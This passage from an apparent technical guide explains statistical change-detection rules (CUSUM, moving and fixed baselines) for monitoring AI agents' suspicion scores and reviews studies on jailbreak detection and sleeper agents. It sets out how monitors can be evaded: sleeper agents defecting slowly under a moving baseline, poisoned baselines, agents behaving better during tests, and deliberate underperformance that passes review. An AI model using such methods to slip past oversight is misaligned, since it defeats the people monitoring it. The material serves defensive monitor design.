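*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t*) − *k*), with an alarm when *S*(*t*) ≥ *h*.

The allowance *k* is δ/2, halfway between the normal mean and the mean the designer wants to detect, so the total tends to fall during normal work and rise under misbehavior. The threshold *h* sets how much evidence an alarm requires. With δ = 1 and *h* = 4.77, an alarm means some recent run of scores is at least about 118 times (e^4.77) as probable under misbehavior as in normal work. If misbehavior is rare enough, normal work can still be the more likely explanation.

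The floor at zero keeps an agent's earlier harmless scores from offsetting later misbehavior. Without it, 200 harmless scores would bring the total to about −100, and misbehavior with a mean score of 1 would take about 200 more scores to bring it back to zero. With the floor, *S*(*t*) equals the largest sum of excesses over any run of scores that ends now, or zero if all those sums are negative. The designer therefore doesn't have to guess when misbehavior began.

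Subtracting the log of the starting odds from calibrated log-odds leaves the log-likelihood ratio. This ratio already averages below zero in normal work, so the designer doesn't need to subtract a further allowance.

### Ten scores by hand

The next table uses an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 4.77. The last column leaves out the floor.

| Position | Score | Score minus 0.5 | CUSUM total | Total without the floor |
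|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 4 | −1.1 | −1.6 | 0 | −1.6 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.9 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 6.1 | 4.5 |

The CUSUM escalates at the tenth score, although no score exceeds 2.2. Without the floor, the low scores at the start would have delayed the alarm.

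The total also gives a reviewer some idea of where to look. It was last at zero at position 4, so the suspicious run covers positions 5 to 10. The run's estimated average score is *k* plus the total divided by the length of the run, or 0.5 + 6.1/6 = 1.5. Both the starting point and the average are rough estimates. In a worked example in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, the shift begins at the eighth value and the alarm comes at the twelfth, but the total had been above zero since the second. If each value were a session's score, a reviewer who started from the last zero would read six harmless sessions first.

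### What the theorems prove

Page judged his rule by its false-alarm interval and its delay in detecting a change that was present from the start. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, turned the choice of a rule into an optimization problem. Let *T* be the time of the alarm and γ the shortest acceptable false-alarm interval. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, write Lorden's problem as minimizing

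*d*(*T*) = sup over *t* of ess sup E_*t*[(*T* − *t* + 1)⁺ | *X*₁, …, *X*_(*t*−1)], subject to E_∞[*T*] ≥ γ.

E_*t* is the average when misbehavior starts at score *t*, and E_∞ is the average when it never starts. The "ess sup" takes the worst history of scores before *t*, and the outer "sup" takes the worst starting time. For a CUSUM, the worst history leaves the total at zero when the misbehavior begins.

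Lorden proved that CUSUM comes close to the best possible *d*(*T*) as γ grows, and that the best possible delay grows like

log γ / *D*,

where *D* is the average log-likelihood ratio per score under misbehavior, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. According to the review *Beyond boundaries* (2024), this was the first optimality result for the worst-case version of the problem. The proof treats a detection rule as a collection of one-sided tests, with a new test starting at every score.

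For bell curves *D* is δ²/2, so a monitor that doubles the shift between normal work and misbehavior cuts the delay to about a quarter. That is a larger reduction than tuning *k* or *h* is likely to achieve. With a shift of 1, doubling the false-alarm interval from 741 to 1,482 adds only about 1.4 scores to the delay of a CUSUM, but lengthens that of a level rule from 44 scores to 73.

Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, showed that γ need not be large. If *h* makes the false-alarm interval exactly γ, no other rule with a false-alarm interval of at least γ has a smaller *d*(*T*).

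These theorems assume that the designer knows the distribution of scores before and after the change, that scores are independent, and that the distribution changes only once and permanently. None of these assumptions fully holds for agents.

The distribution of scores under misbehavior is the least known, since agents can misbehave in many ways, but a wrong guess about it has little effect, as the delays for different allowances will show. An error in the distribution under normal behavior is more serious. If the true mean under normal behavior is 0.25 instead of 0, a CUSUM with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 4.77 gives a false alarm every 124 scores instead of every 741. A level rule with a threshold of 3 gives one every 336. The CUSUM's false alarm rate rises more because it adds up the error in the assumed mean along with the evidence.

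A weaker form of the result holds for dependent scores. According to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), Tze Leung Lai showed in 1998 that, under regularity conditions, CUSUM remains close to optimal when the interval between false alarms is long. Each likelihood ratio must then account for the earlier scores, so the theorem doesn't cover a CUSUM that simply adds up correlated scores.

The assumption that behavior changes once and stays changed is doubtful for an agent that misbehaves during a single task and then returns to normal. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) points out that average delay may be the wrong criterion when an alarm raised after the episode ends is too late. A designer worried about ten-session episodes should measure the share that trigger an alarm within ten sessions. Xie allows for behavior that keeps changing after the first change.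 Ramtin and colleagues prove that Lorden's delay formula fails for an adversary who knows the false-alarm interval and adjusts to it.

### Delays compared with the level rule

David Siegmund's approximation from 1985 gives the average time to an alarm without simulation. Maghsoodloo states it as

average time = (exp(−2Δ*b*) + 2Δ*b* − 1) / (2Δ²), with Δ = μ − *k* and *b* = *h* + 1.166,

where μ is the true mean of the scores. When μ equals *k*, the formula reduces to *b*². The 1.166 corrects for the fact that scores arrive one at a time, so the total jumps past its limits instead of landing exactly on them.

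With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 4.77, *b* is 5.936. For normal work Δ is −0.5, so the average time to a false alarm is 2(e^5.936 − 5.936 − 1), or about 743 scores. That nearly matches the 741 of a level rule with a threshold of 3. Siegmund's formula is accurate for small shifts. For *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 3, it gives 118.6 when the mean is 0 and 17.36 when the mean is 0.5, while R Documentation's *xcusum.arl* lists exact values of 117.4 and 17.35. The formula slightly underestimates the delay for large shifts, so the last four CUSUM delays below come from more direct calculation.

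| Lasting shift | Level rule, threshold 3 | CUSUM, *k* = 0.5, *h* = 4.77 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 161 | 35 |
| 1 | 44 | 9.9 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The CUSUM needs 126 fewer scores to detect a shift of 0.5 and less than one extra score to detect shifts of 3 or more. But the extra delay is this small only if the shift lasts long enough to produce a second high score, and waiting for another score may be too late if the misbehavior is a single catastrophic act.

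Scores with a long upper tail widen the CUSUM's advantage. With exponential scores, the false-alarm interval of this CUSUM falls from 741 to 161, while the level rule's falls to 55. Raising the CUSUM's threshold to about 7.3 restores its interval to 741. It then takes 75, 16 and 3.5 scores to detect shifts of 0.5, 1 and 3, while a level rule with the same interval takes 449, 273 and 37. A single extreme score affects a sum less than it affects a rule based on individual scores. Since real suspicion scores are probably closer to exponential than to normal, this is a stronger argument for accumulation than the usual textbook comparison.

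### Choosing the allowance

An allowance of *k* is best for a lasting shift of 2*k*. The following approximate delays come from Siegmund's formula, with each CUSUM threshold set for a false-alarm interval of 741.

| Rule | Threshold | Shift 0.25 | Shift 0.5 | Shift 1 | Shift 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, *k* = 0.25 | 8.0 | 84 | 29 | 11 | 5 |
| CUSUM, *k* = 0.5 | 4.8 | 124 | 35 | 10 | 4 |
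| CUSUM, *k* = 1 | 2.5 | 207 | 68 | 13 | 3 |
| Level rule | 3 | 336 | 161 | 44 | 6 |

At a shift of 1, an allowance half or twice the ideal adds one to three scores to the delay. The differences are larger for small shifts, where *k* = 1 takes more than twice as long as *k* = 0.25. A designer who is unsure of the shift's size should therefore lean toward the smaller allowance, provided the baseline is accurate, because a smaller allowance leaves less room for error in the normal mean.

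The size of a slow climb keeps changing, so no single allowance is right for all of it. Suppose an agent's average rises by 0.01 with each score. When the average reaches 0.5, the total of a CUSUM with *k* = 0.5 stops drifting downward. Even if the average then stopped rising, chance fluctuations would carry the total over the threshold within about 35 scores. The alarm typically comes after roughly 60 scores, compared with about 90 for the level rule. The CUSUM has a smaller advantage on a climb than on a small lasting step, because a climb eventually produces scores high enough for the level rule too.

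When staff restart a stream, for example after correcting a misbehaving model, they may want extra sensitivity in case the correction failed. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* describes a *head start*, in which the total begins at *h*/2 instead of zero. For a two-sided chart with *h* = 5, a head start cuts the delay in detecting a shift of 1 from 10.4 values to 6.35. It shortens the false-alarm interval only from 465 values to 430, because in normal work the total soon drifts back to zero.

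### Averages, sums over starting times and e-detectors

An *exponentially weighted moving average* (EWMA) is a common alternative to CUSUM. It updates an average *z* with each score *x*(*t*), using *z*(*t*) = λ*x*(*t*) + (1 − λ)*z*(*t* − 1), and escalates when *z* exceeds a limit. A larger λ makes older scores lose weight faster. The textbook chapter compares two-sided charts with the same false-alarm interval of 465. An EWMA with λ = 0.2 takes 40.4, 10.4 and 2.4 values to detect shifts of 0.5, 1 and 3, while a CUSUM takes 38.0, 10.4 and 2.6.

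Because the delays are so similar, the choice depends on other properties. An EWMA is easier to explain because it estimates an agent's current average suspicion. But it has no floor, so a stretch of unusually low scores pulls it down, and it then takes longer to reach its limit when misbehavior begins. If the average is −0.9 when a shift of 2 begins, an EWMA with λ = 0.2 needs about five scores to reach its limit, compared with three if it starts at zero. A designer can fix this by adding a floor at zero and recalculating the limit.

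The Shiryaev–Roberts rule changes how the evidence from different starting times combines. A CUSUM uses the single starting time that makes misbehavior look most likely. The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic *R*, as Lorden and Pollak (2005) define it, adds up the likelihood ratios for every possible starting time. If Λ(*t*) is the likelihood ratio of the latest score, then

*R*(*t*) = (1 + *R*(*t* − 1)) × Λ(*t*).

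In normal work, Λ averages 1, so *R* grows by an average of one per score. Reaching a threshold of 741 therefore takes at least 741 scores on average, and this bound involves no approximation. On the ten scores worked by hand, with δ = 1, *R* is 205 after the ninth score and 1,127 after the tenth, so this rule escalates at the tenth score, as the CUSUM does.

Which of the two rules is better depends on the definition of delay. Moshe Pollak kept Lorden's worst starting time but averaged over the histories that had not yet set off an alarm, instead of using the worst one, according to the survey *Quickest Change Detection* (2012). Pollak's *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* (1985) gives a rule whose delay by this measure comes arbitrarily close to the minimum as the false-alarm interval grows. The plain Shiryaev–Roberts rule also comes very close, according to *Change, dependence,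 and discovery*. For a monitor with imperfect scores, errors in the assumed distributions will usually matter more than the difference between these definitions of delay.

*E-detectors* (2022) tries to reduce the dependence on those distributions by replacing the likelihood ratio with an *e-process*, a nonnegative quantity computed from the scores. In normal work, its average never exceeds 1, no matter when the analyst stops or which distribution in a broad class is the true one. Applying the same recursions to the e-process gives versions of CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts with a guaranteed false-alarm interval.

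Suppose raw scores lie between 0 and 1, and that the expected harmless score, given everything so far, is never above 0.1. The designer can then replace the likelihood ratio with 1 + 2(*x* − 0.1), where *x* is the raw score. A score of 0 contributes a factor of 0.8, a score of 0.1 a factor of 1, and a score of 0.5 a factor of 1.8. In normal work, the average factor is at most 1, so a Shiryaev–Roberts total built from these factors takes at least 741 scores on average to reach a threshold of 741. This holds even if the scores are skewed or depend on one another. An agent that scores 0.2 every time crosses the threshold after 27 scores.

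The 2 in that formula is a guess at how large the excess will be. A designer who doesn't know the size can average several detectors that use different guesses. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that the average is still an e-detector. Detectors with guarantees like these tend to need more evidence to escalate than detectors with tuned thresholds. CUSUM has a comparable general guarantee: a threshold of log γ on the log-likelihood scale always gives an average interval between false alarms of at least γ. For an interval of 741, that threshold is 6.6, compared with 4.77 when tuned. With bell-curve scores, the higher threshold gives an actual interval of about 4,700 and raises the delay for a shift of 1 from 9.9 to 13.5.

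A designer might limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm on a stream, instead of setting a minimum average interval between false alarms. *E-detectors* notes that the delay in detecting a change then typically grows with the logarithm of how long the stream ran before the change, so the worst average delay has no upper limit. For an agent that runs indefinitely, setting a minimum average interval is more practical.

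*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) describes a detector that tests whether any single distribution in a class could have produced the whole stream, without requiring separate sets of normal and abnormal distributions. This suits a new agent with no recorded baseline, but the detector would miss an agent that misbehaves in the same way from its first session, because that agent's behavior never changes.

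### SafeDream

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a CUSUM to detect jailbreaks, which are a user's attempts to get a language model to produce content it should refuse. In a multi-turn jailbreak, each message looks fairly innocent and the conversation moves gradually toward the harmful request. The stream here is a conversation, and the suspicion is about the user as much as the model.

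At each turn, SafeDream feeds the internal activations of Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, into a small network that outputs a risk score between 0 and 1. SafeDream converts the score to log-odds and runs a CUSUM on it, with the average log-odds of harmless conversations as the allowance. If the total is high but below the threshold, a second network simulates eight hostile and eight harmless continuations of three turns each. SafeDream raises an early alarm if the hostile ones push the total much higher than the harmless ones do.

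Yan and colleagues tested it on three collections of multi-turn attacks, each paired with harmless conversations on the same topics. On average, the alarm came 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model first gave a harmful answer, and 6.6 to 8.0 percent of harmless conversations set off a false alarm. Five classifiers that judged each turn separately detected attacks, on average, after the harmful answer. Those classifiers ran at their default thresholds, so the comparison doesn't hold the false alarm rate constant.

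Removing one part at a time suggests what the CUSUM contributed on the largest collection, which has 30,695 attack conversations of about five turns each.

| Version | Attacks caught | False alarms | Turns of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 |
| Without the CUSUM | 93.8% | 13.8% | 1.49 |
| Without simulated continuations | 75.4% | 10.2% | 0.53 |

The version without accumulation caught more attacks and caught them earlier, but raised many more false alarms. Raising the threshold on individual turns might have reduced false alarms as accumulation did, with the same loss of detections and speed, but the experiment doesn't test that. In the third row, false alarms rose when simulated continuations were taken out of the alarm rule. That change alone can only remove alarms, so this version must also have differed in its training or thresholds.

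SafeDream, by Yan and colleagues, cites Moustakides's theorem in support of the CUSUM but sets the allowance at the normal mean, whereas the theorem calls for one between the normal mean and the misbehaving mean. The total therefore has no downward drift during normal work and wanders upward by chance. On the standardized scale, a CUSUM with *k* = 0 and *h* = 4.77 gives a false alarm every 35 scores on average. Restoring an interval of 741 scores between false alarms requires a threshold of about 26, which lengthens the delay in detecting a shift of 1 from 10 scores to 27. This hardly matters in a five-turn conversation, but it would in an agent session with hundreds of steps.

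SafeDream also limits its risk scores to between 0.000001 and 0.999999, so a single turn can add nearly 14 to the total before the allowance is subtracted. One extreme turn may therefore set off the alarm by itself. Tighter limits would reserve the CUSUM for weak evidence and leave extreme scores to a level rule.

SafeDream's warning time depends on which answer counts as the first harmful one. Yan and colleagues used the first turn that at least two of three classifiers judged harmful. If one classifier is enough, SafeDream's alarm comes on average 1.53 turns too late, though still earlier than those of the strongest competitors compared on this measure. All the experiments used one target model, and the method needs access to the model's activations.

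### Accumulating on several channels

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) applied the idea to agents, using 2,823 episodes. Dubey injected most of the failures, such as loops, cascades of tool errors, abandoned goals and corrupted data. These are closer to malfunction than to sabotage. The monitor calls no language model and takes about 0.2 milliseconds per step.

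The monitor reads three channels: the content of each step, the agent's uncertainty about its own words, and details of the action such as the tool and the time taken. For each channel, a network trained only on healthy episodes predicts the next step, and the prediction error is the suspicion score. Each channel has its own CUSUM, and the monitor escalates when the largest of the three totals crosses a threshold, which is based on the highest totals that healthy episodes reach.

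Keeping a separate total for each channel helps when misbehavior affects only one of them. Suppose there are three independent channels, and misbehavior raises the mean of one by one standard deviation. Running three separate CUSUMs gives three times as many false alarms, so their thresholds must rise from 4.77 to about 5.85 to keep the combined interval between false alarms at 741 scores. This increases the detection delay from 10 scores to 12. Averaging the channels first shrinks the shift to 0.58 standard deviations of the average, and detection takes about 23 scores even with the best allowance for that shift. If misbehavior raises all three channels by the same amount, averaging is faster, with a delay of about 4 scores. In Dubey's simulations, taking the largest channel total contributed more than the choice of prediction network.

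Accumulation helps more when an episode continues for longer after a failure. On 1,002 episodes with injected failures, Dubey compared the monitor with a memoryless one that judged each step by its distance from normal. The accumulating monitor's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when the episode ended within three steps of the failure, 14 points with four to eight steps, and 40 points with nine or more.

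On AFTraj-2K, an outside collection of 1,882 agent runs, 61 percent of failures came within three steps of the end, and only 7 percent came with nine or more steps remaining. The monitor ranked failed runs above healthy ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.745, but at a threshold meant to allow 5 percent false alarms it caught only 4.8 percent of failures. On a much shorter timescale, *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) trained a network to act as a CUSUM within a single answer and detect where a model starts making things up. The network took an average of 11 to 13 tokens to detect this, compared with 31 for a detector that scored each token separately at the same false-alarm rate. Those averages cover only the cases it caught, so they exclude any fabrication that ended before the evidence had built up.

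Some of Dubey's successes may have depended little on accumulation. In the example traces, the alarm came one step after each injected failure that it detected, and the totals ranged over twelve orders of magnitude. Such totals probably come from a few enormous prediction errors, which a level rule would also have caught.

Slow drift away from the goal evaded every monitor of this kind that Dubey tested, even though cumulative rules seem best suited to detecting it. Abrupt changes of goal were much easier to detect. If each step follows predictably from the last, the prediction error stays normal and a CUSUM has no excess to add up. A score that compares each step with the original task would register the drift, and Dubey found that a measure of consistency over the whole run detected it, though weakly.

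For some failures, a simple check worked better than any statistical rule. Programs that recomputed an agent's stated total from the data it had received caught 60 percent of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 healthy episodes. The monitor caught 54 percent and raised 11 false alarms on the same episodes.

The monitor also depended heavily on its record of normal behavior. Dubey calibrated it on agents running one model, then applied it to agents running another model with the same tasks and tools. Its AUC was 0.527, about the same as guessing, and it flagged 75 percent of healthy episodes. After it was recalibrated on healthy episodes from the second model, its AUC rose to 0.885.

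## Comparing scores with a fixed or a moving baseline

Dubey's monitor broke down when the agents' model changed, because its baseline came from the old model. A new model is one of several innocent reasons for scores to move. New work can also look suspicious just because it is unfamiliar. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* from NIST (2007), the US standards institute, gives the example of a maintenance job that transfers large files once a month. If the job doesn't run while the detector is learning what is normal, it will probably set off an alarm the next time it runs. Agents that keep memories between sessions also change as they learn. Changing the monitor's version or instructions may shift every score even when the agents stay the same.

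A designer can isolate that last cause by keeping a few hundred old transcripts and scoring them with both versions of the monitor. Because the transcripts are the same, any difference in the scores comes from the monitor. The other causes are harder to separate from misbehavior, and the two basic options for handling them are a fixed baseline and a moving one. A fixed baseline stays the same until someone resets it, while a moving baseline follows the scores, for example as the mean of the last 200.

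### What each rule takes from the baseline

With a fixed baseline, an innocent rise in normal scores has the same effect as misbehavior that raises scores by the same amount, so the detection delays given earlier are also the intervals between false alarms after such a rise. If normal scores rise by 0.5, the level rule gives a false alarm every 161 scores and the CUSUM every 35, compared with every 741 for both before the rise.

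A fall in normal scores causes fewer alarms but makes misbehavior harder to detect. If the normal mean falls by 0.5, misbehavior that adds 1 to each score raises the mean to only 0.5 above its old level. Either rule then takes more than three times as long to detect the misbehavior. No alarm signals this slower detection, so someone has to check for falls in normal scores as well as rises.

A change rule that subtracts the previous score avoids both problems because that score is already a moving baseline. A level rule that subtracts the mean of the last 200 scores is also a change rule, with a baseline of 200 scores instead of one.

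Fixed baselines also need plenty of data. The mean of 400 independent harmless scores has a standard error of 0.05. If the baseline is too low by that amount, the CUSUM's interval between false alarms drops to about 500 scores, and if it is too high by that amount, the interval grows to about 1,100. Zago and Capizzi write in *Cautious learning* that fixed estimates need large samples, while continually updated ones miss small, early shifts and then include the bad data in the baseline.

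### Agents that learn, and one that defects

*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) compares the two kinds of baseline on simulated agents that learn from one another. Five agents, each a small language model with a database of stored answers, shared a set of 50 questions. The answers to ten of these changed from time to time, and the rest stayed fixed. Each agent started with a different share of the answers and could learn the rest only by asking the others. Agents that never replaced a stored answer fell to about 20 percent accuracy on the changing questions, no better than chance, so the job required learning.

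The monitor in this experiment converted the agents' answers into vectors and reduced the state of the whole system in each round to one number. Similar states got similar numbers, but the number did not measure suspicion. The chart raised an alarm when the number was more than *k* standard deviations above or below the baseline mean.

The fixed chart took its baseline from rounds 100 to 300. In the run that Helm and colleagues present, the system then drifted downward and repeatedly crossed the lower limit, although every agent was honest. When the chart instead used a moving baseline from the previous 200 rounds, the system stayed mostly within the limits.

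The next test added a sleeper agent, which behaves normally until a set moment. From round 400 it sometimes answered with a fixed, useless phrase, with a probability that rose to 75 percent. When the rise took 10 rounds, the moving chart gave several alarms in a row. When it took 800, the chart's limits drifted with the system and it gave few alarms. The other agents' accuracy fell sharply after the fast rise but partly recovered. After the slow rise, it declined gradually and settled at a lower level.

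Those are single runs, so Helm and colleagues also ran 100 replications each of no defection, a fast defection over 100 rounds and a slow one over 800, with *k* set to 2, 3 and 5. To save money, they replaced the language model with a function that looks up stored answers, which had given similar results. The fast defection produced a clear peak in alarms at all three settings. The slow one produced fewer alarms, and at the least sensitive setting, *k* = 5, it was nearly indistinguishable from no defection.

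The result at *k* = 5 is less striking than it sounds. If the numbers follow a bell curve, such a chart gives a false alarm only about once in 1.7 million rounds, so it detects little except abrupt changes. The replications tested only the moving chart, so they don't measure how soon a fixed chart would have caught the slow defection or how many false alarms it would have given first. The method also computed each round's number from the whole run, including later rounds, which a live monitor can't do.

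Simulations with up to 100,000 agents gave mixed results. In one of them, 100 sleepers got their phrase into the memories of 57 percent of the honest agents, yet the chart produced fewer alarms than in matched runs without sleepers. Several other comparisons rest on four or fewer alarms. With a smaller pool of questions, a single sleeper's phrase reached every honest agent, and the alarm rate rose by 40 to 80 percent in networks of 1,000 agents or more. Helm and colleagues found this rise by comparing 30 pooled runs with 30 clean ones, but a company watching its own agents has only one run and no clean copy to compare it with.

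### How a window absorbs a lasting shift

A moving chart can stop detecting a shift that persists. Suppose scores are independent and identically distributed, and from some moment on a shift adds the same amount to each. Once the window contains only shifted scores, its mean has risen by that amount and its standard deviation is unchanged. The standardized score, (score − window mean) / window standard deviation, then has the same distribution as in normal work, so the chance of an alarm returns to the false-alarm rate even though the shift continues.

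The next table shows the chance of at least one alarm under a level rule with a threshold of 3. The moving baseline here re-estimates only the mean, using the last 200 scores.

| Lasting shift | Fixed baseline, first 200 scores | Fixed baseline, next 200 | Moving baseline, first 200 scores | Moving baseline, next 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 71% | 48% | 24% |
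| 1 | 99% | 99% | 81% | 24% |

A large jump stops standing out even sooner if the monitor re-estimates the standard deviation as well as the mean, as Helm and colleagues do. While the window holds scores from before and after the jump, the gap between them inflates its standard deviation. If a share *p* of the window comes from after a very large jump, the latest score is only about √((1 − *p*)/*p*) standard deviations above the window mean. That drops below 3 once *p* passes one tenth, which takes about 20 scores in a window of 200. Helm and colleagues state as a corollary that a large enough shift stays more detectable than chance until the window is full. The inflation, which their argument leaves out, makes the corollary false, but the lemma still holds. A designer can counter the problem by taking the standard deviation from a fixed record and keeping each alarm open until someone has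 reviewed it.

A CUSUM on a moving baseline has the same weakness, because the weakness comes from the baseline rather than the rule. After a sudden rise of 1, the expected excess over an allowance of 0.5 starts at 0.5 and shrinks to zero over the next 100 scores. The total could reach about 25 by then, so it should easily pass a threshold of 4.77. Over the following 100 scores, the excess is negative and the total falls back to around zero. After a gradual rise, the window mean follows close behind the scores, so little excess accumulates. A fixed baseline preserves the excess, but the CUSUM then adds up innocent drift as well.

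### What Helm and colleagues prove and what they conjecture

Their main theorem is that, against any moving chart of this kind, enough sleeper agents defecting slowly enough can displace the system while keeping the chance of an alarm in each round arbitrarily close to the false-alarm rate. The displacement can be any amount below a ceiling that depends on the system.

The proof assumes that the charted numbers are independent and thin-tailed in normal operation. It also assumes that displacement grows in proportion to the number of defections, that it becomes more predictable with more sleepers, and that a low rate of defection has a correspondingly small effect on the chart in each round. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that independence fails even in their own simulation. They did not derive the conditions on defection from how the agents behave.

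"Undetected" in this theorem means that alarms are no more frequent than usual, so some still occur. A rule with a false-alarm interval of 741 still escalates a slow defector about once every 741 scores, and more of these alarms occur during a slower defection. If reviewers can recognize the misbehavior, these alarms serve as random audits.

According to a second theorem, moving baselines tolerate learning but miss slow adversaries, while fixed baselines catch slow adversaries but don't tolerate learning. The proof shows that a moving baseline can miss slow defection and that a fixed one flags any innocent shift that is large compared with its limits. The claimed strengths are less certain, because a moving baseline still raises alarms after an abrupt innocent change, such as a model release, and a fixed one can miss misbehavior that stays within its limits. The harm from such misbehavior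 is bounded, and a later section works out the bound.

Helm and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that no monitoring procedure can tolerate all legitimate learning and also detect every adversary. The conjecture is hard to doubt for a rule that uses only the scores, because no calculation on the scores can separate learning from sabotage if both change them in the same way. A monitor that also receives release dates and reviewers' verdicts has more information for telling them apart. Helm and colleagues expect the trade-off to persist even for monitors that read an agent's reasoning and tool calls, but they call this an open question.

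### Poisoned baselines

Security engineers knew about this problem long before there were AI agents to monitor. A set of slides from SRI, a research institute, describes an intrusion detector called NIDES that updated its profile of each user daily. The slides list slowly moving to a new norm as a way to defeat it. Possible remedies include default profiles, profiles for groups of users, and tests for trends.

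In *ANTIDOTE* (2009), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues studied a detector of unusual traffic on a backbone network. Because traffic kept changing, the detector relearned each week what was normal. An attacker could therefore add spurious traffic during the learning period so that a later attack looked ordinary, and spread this poisoning over several weeks to make it less noticeable. In an earlier abstract, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), the same group reported that poisoning could make an attack six times as likely to escape detection.

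The original detector looked for the directions in which traffic had the highest variance, which a few extreme values can inflate. The defense, ANTIDOTE, instead used medians to measure how much traffic varied, and its alarm threshold allowed for longer tails. It did about as well as the original on clean data and far better on poisoned data.

For suspicion scores, the equivalent is to replace the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the typical distance from the median. A few extreme scores then have little effect on the baseline. But many slightly raised scores can still raise it, since the median rises by 0.3 if every score does.

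Limiting how much of the baseline any one agent supplies gives a firmer guarantee. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) analyzed detectors that flag points far from a running mean. The amount of data an attacker needs to drag the mean grows in proportion to the distance if the mean covers a finite window, and exponentially if it covers all past data, but a mean over all past data adapts poorly to legitimate change. They proved that the attacker's gain has a strict upper limit if the attacker controls only a limited share of the data.

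A rough version of that limit is easy to derive for suspicion scores. Suppose one agent supplies a share ν of the scores in a common baseline, the honest scores average 0, and the monitor excludes any score more than 3 above the baseline mean *m*. The agent can at most hold the mean at the point where *m* = ν(*m* + 3), which gives

*m* = 3ν / (1 − ν).

An agent that supplies 5 percent of the scores can raise the baseline by at most 0.16, and one of 1,000 equally active agents can raise it by at most 0.003. When an agent's own recent scores form its entire baseline, ν is 1 and the agent can raise the baseline without limit. This difference is a strong argument for pooled baselines, but pooling fails if the misbehavior spreads from agent to agent, as in the simulation by Helm and colleagues. It also fails if all the agents run the same misaligned model, because the share of bad scores is then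 close to 1.

*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) tested gradual poisoning on neural-network detectors for industrial plants and found them more robust than detectors in other fields. Nobody appears to have run a comparable test on monitors of deployed AI agents.

### Re-estimating at known events

A designer can keep the baseline fixed and re-estimate it only after a known change to the model, the tools or the monitor. Similarly, administrators of US military networks must rebuild baselines when mission requirements change or when they expect traffic patterns to change significantly (STIG Viewer, *Products collecting baselines for anomaly-based detection must have their baselines rebuilt*, 2024).

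If the new scores come only from real work, the monitor lacks a good baseline just after a release, when it is probably most needed. Test runs can provide one sooner. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) proposes running an agent repeatedly on the same task, with the model version, configuration, tools and starting memory unchanged, to measure its normal variation. This takes several hundred runs per release, and the test tasks never quite match real work. An agent that can tell it is being tested may also behave better than usual, which would make the baseline too low and cause false alarms later.

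Gradual changes that have no date, such as the buildup of an agent's memories or shifts in what users ask for, still cause false alarms between resets. Resets can also throw away evidence. If a CUSUM total is halfway to its threshold when the company releases an update, setting it to zero clears the agent for no good reason, so the designer should carry the total over or have someone review the case first. The worst remaining error is missing a new model that misbehaves from its first day.

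### Auditing the data for a new baseline

Reviewers can reduce that risk by reading a random sample of transcripts before the scores enter the baseline. If they read 100 and find nothing wrong, they can be 95 percent confident that misbehavior makes up less than about 3 percent of the batch. If 3 percent of the sessions scored 3 points above normal, the baseline would rise by only 0.09 points. A team that reads 50 transcripts a week would need two weeks to read 100.

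The calculation assumes that reviewers recognize misbehavior when they read it. An agent that does all its work slightly worse than it could might pass every review, and then the whole batch would be bad, not just 3 percent of it.

Better statistics probably can't replace the audit. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tested a detector designed to respond only to harmful changes in a model's data, without access to the correct answers (labels). It was the best of the detectors compared but gave false alarms on some harmless changes, which its developers regard as the realistic limit for a monitor without labels. With labels, a monitor can test for harm directly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests whether a model's expected loss has risen too far above its level under reference conditions, and ignores other changes. *WATCH*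 (2025) adapts to benign shifts and gives an alarm when the adaptation fails. For AI agents, the closest equivalent to loss is the share of audited sessions that contain misbehavior. That share is tiny, so detecting a rise in it takes a great many audits.

Delaying updates takes fewer resources. *CautiousLearning* (Capizzi and Masarotto, 2019) provides control charts that do this, and Zago and Capizzi stop updating when new data might bias the estimates. With a CUSUM, the designer could hold back new scores while the total is well above zero and add them to the baseline once the total returns to zero. Discarding them would bias the baseline downward by removing high scores. A delay keeps a sudden shift out of the baseline long enough for the alarm to go off, but it doesn't keep out a rise too slow to lift the total.

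### Keeping an old reference and tracking the baseline

To catch slow rises, a monitor needs a fixed reference as well as a moving baseline. Suppose the reference is the mean of 1,000 audited scores and the moving baseline is the mean of the last 200. Measure the difference between them in units of a single score's standard deviation. If nothing has changed and the scores are independent, this difference has a standard deviation of √(1/200 + 1/1000), or about 0.077, so an alarm set at three standard deviations goes off when the difference exceeds 0.23. Even a slow rise triggers the alarm once the difference passes that limit. Scores that depend on one another need a wider limit.

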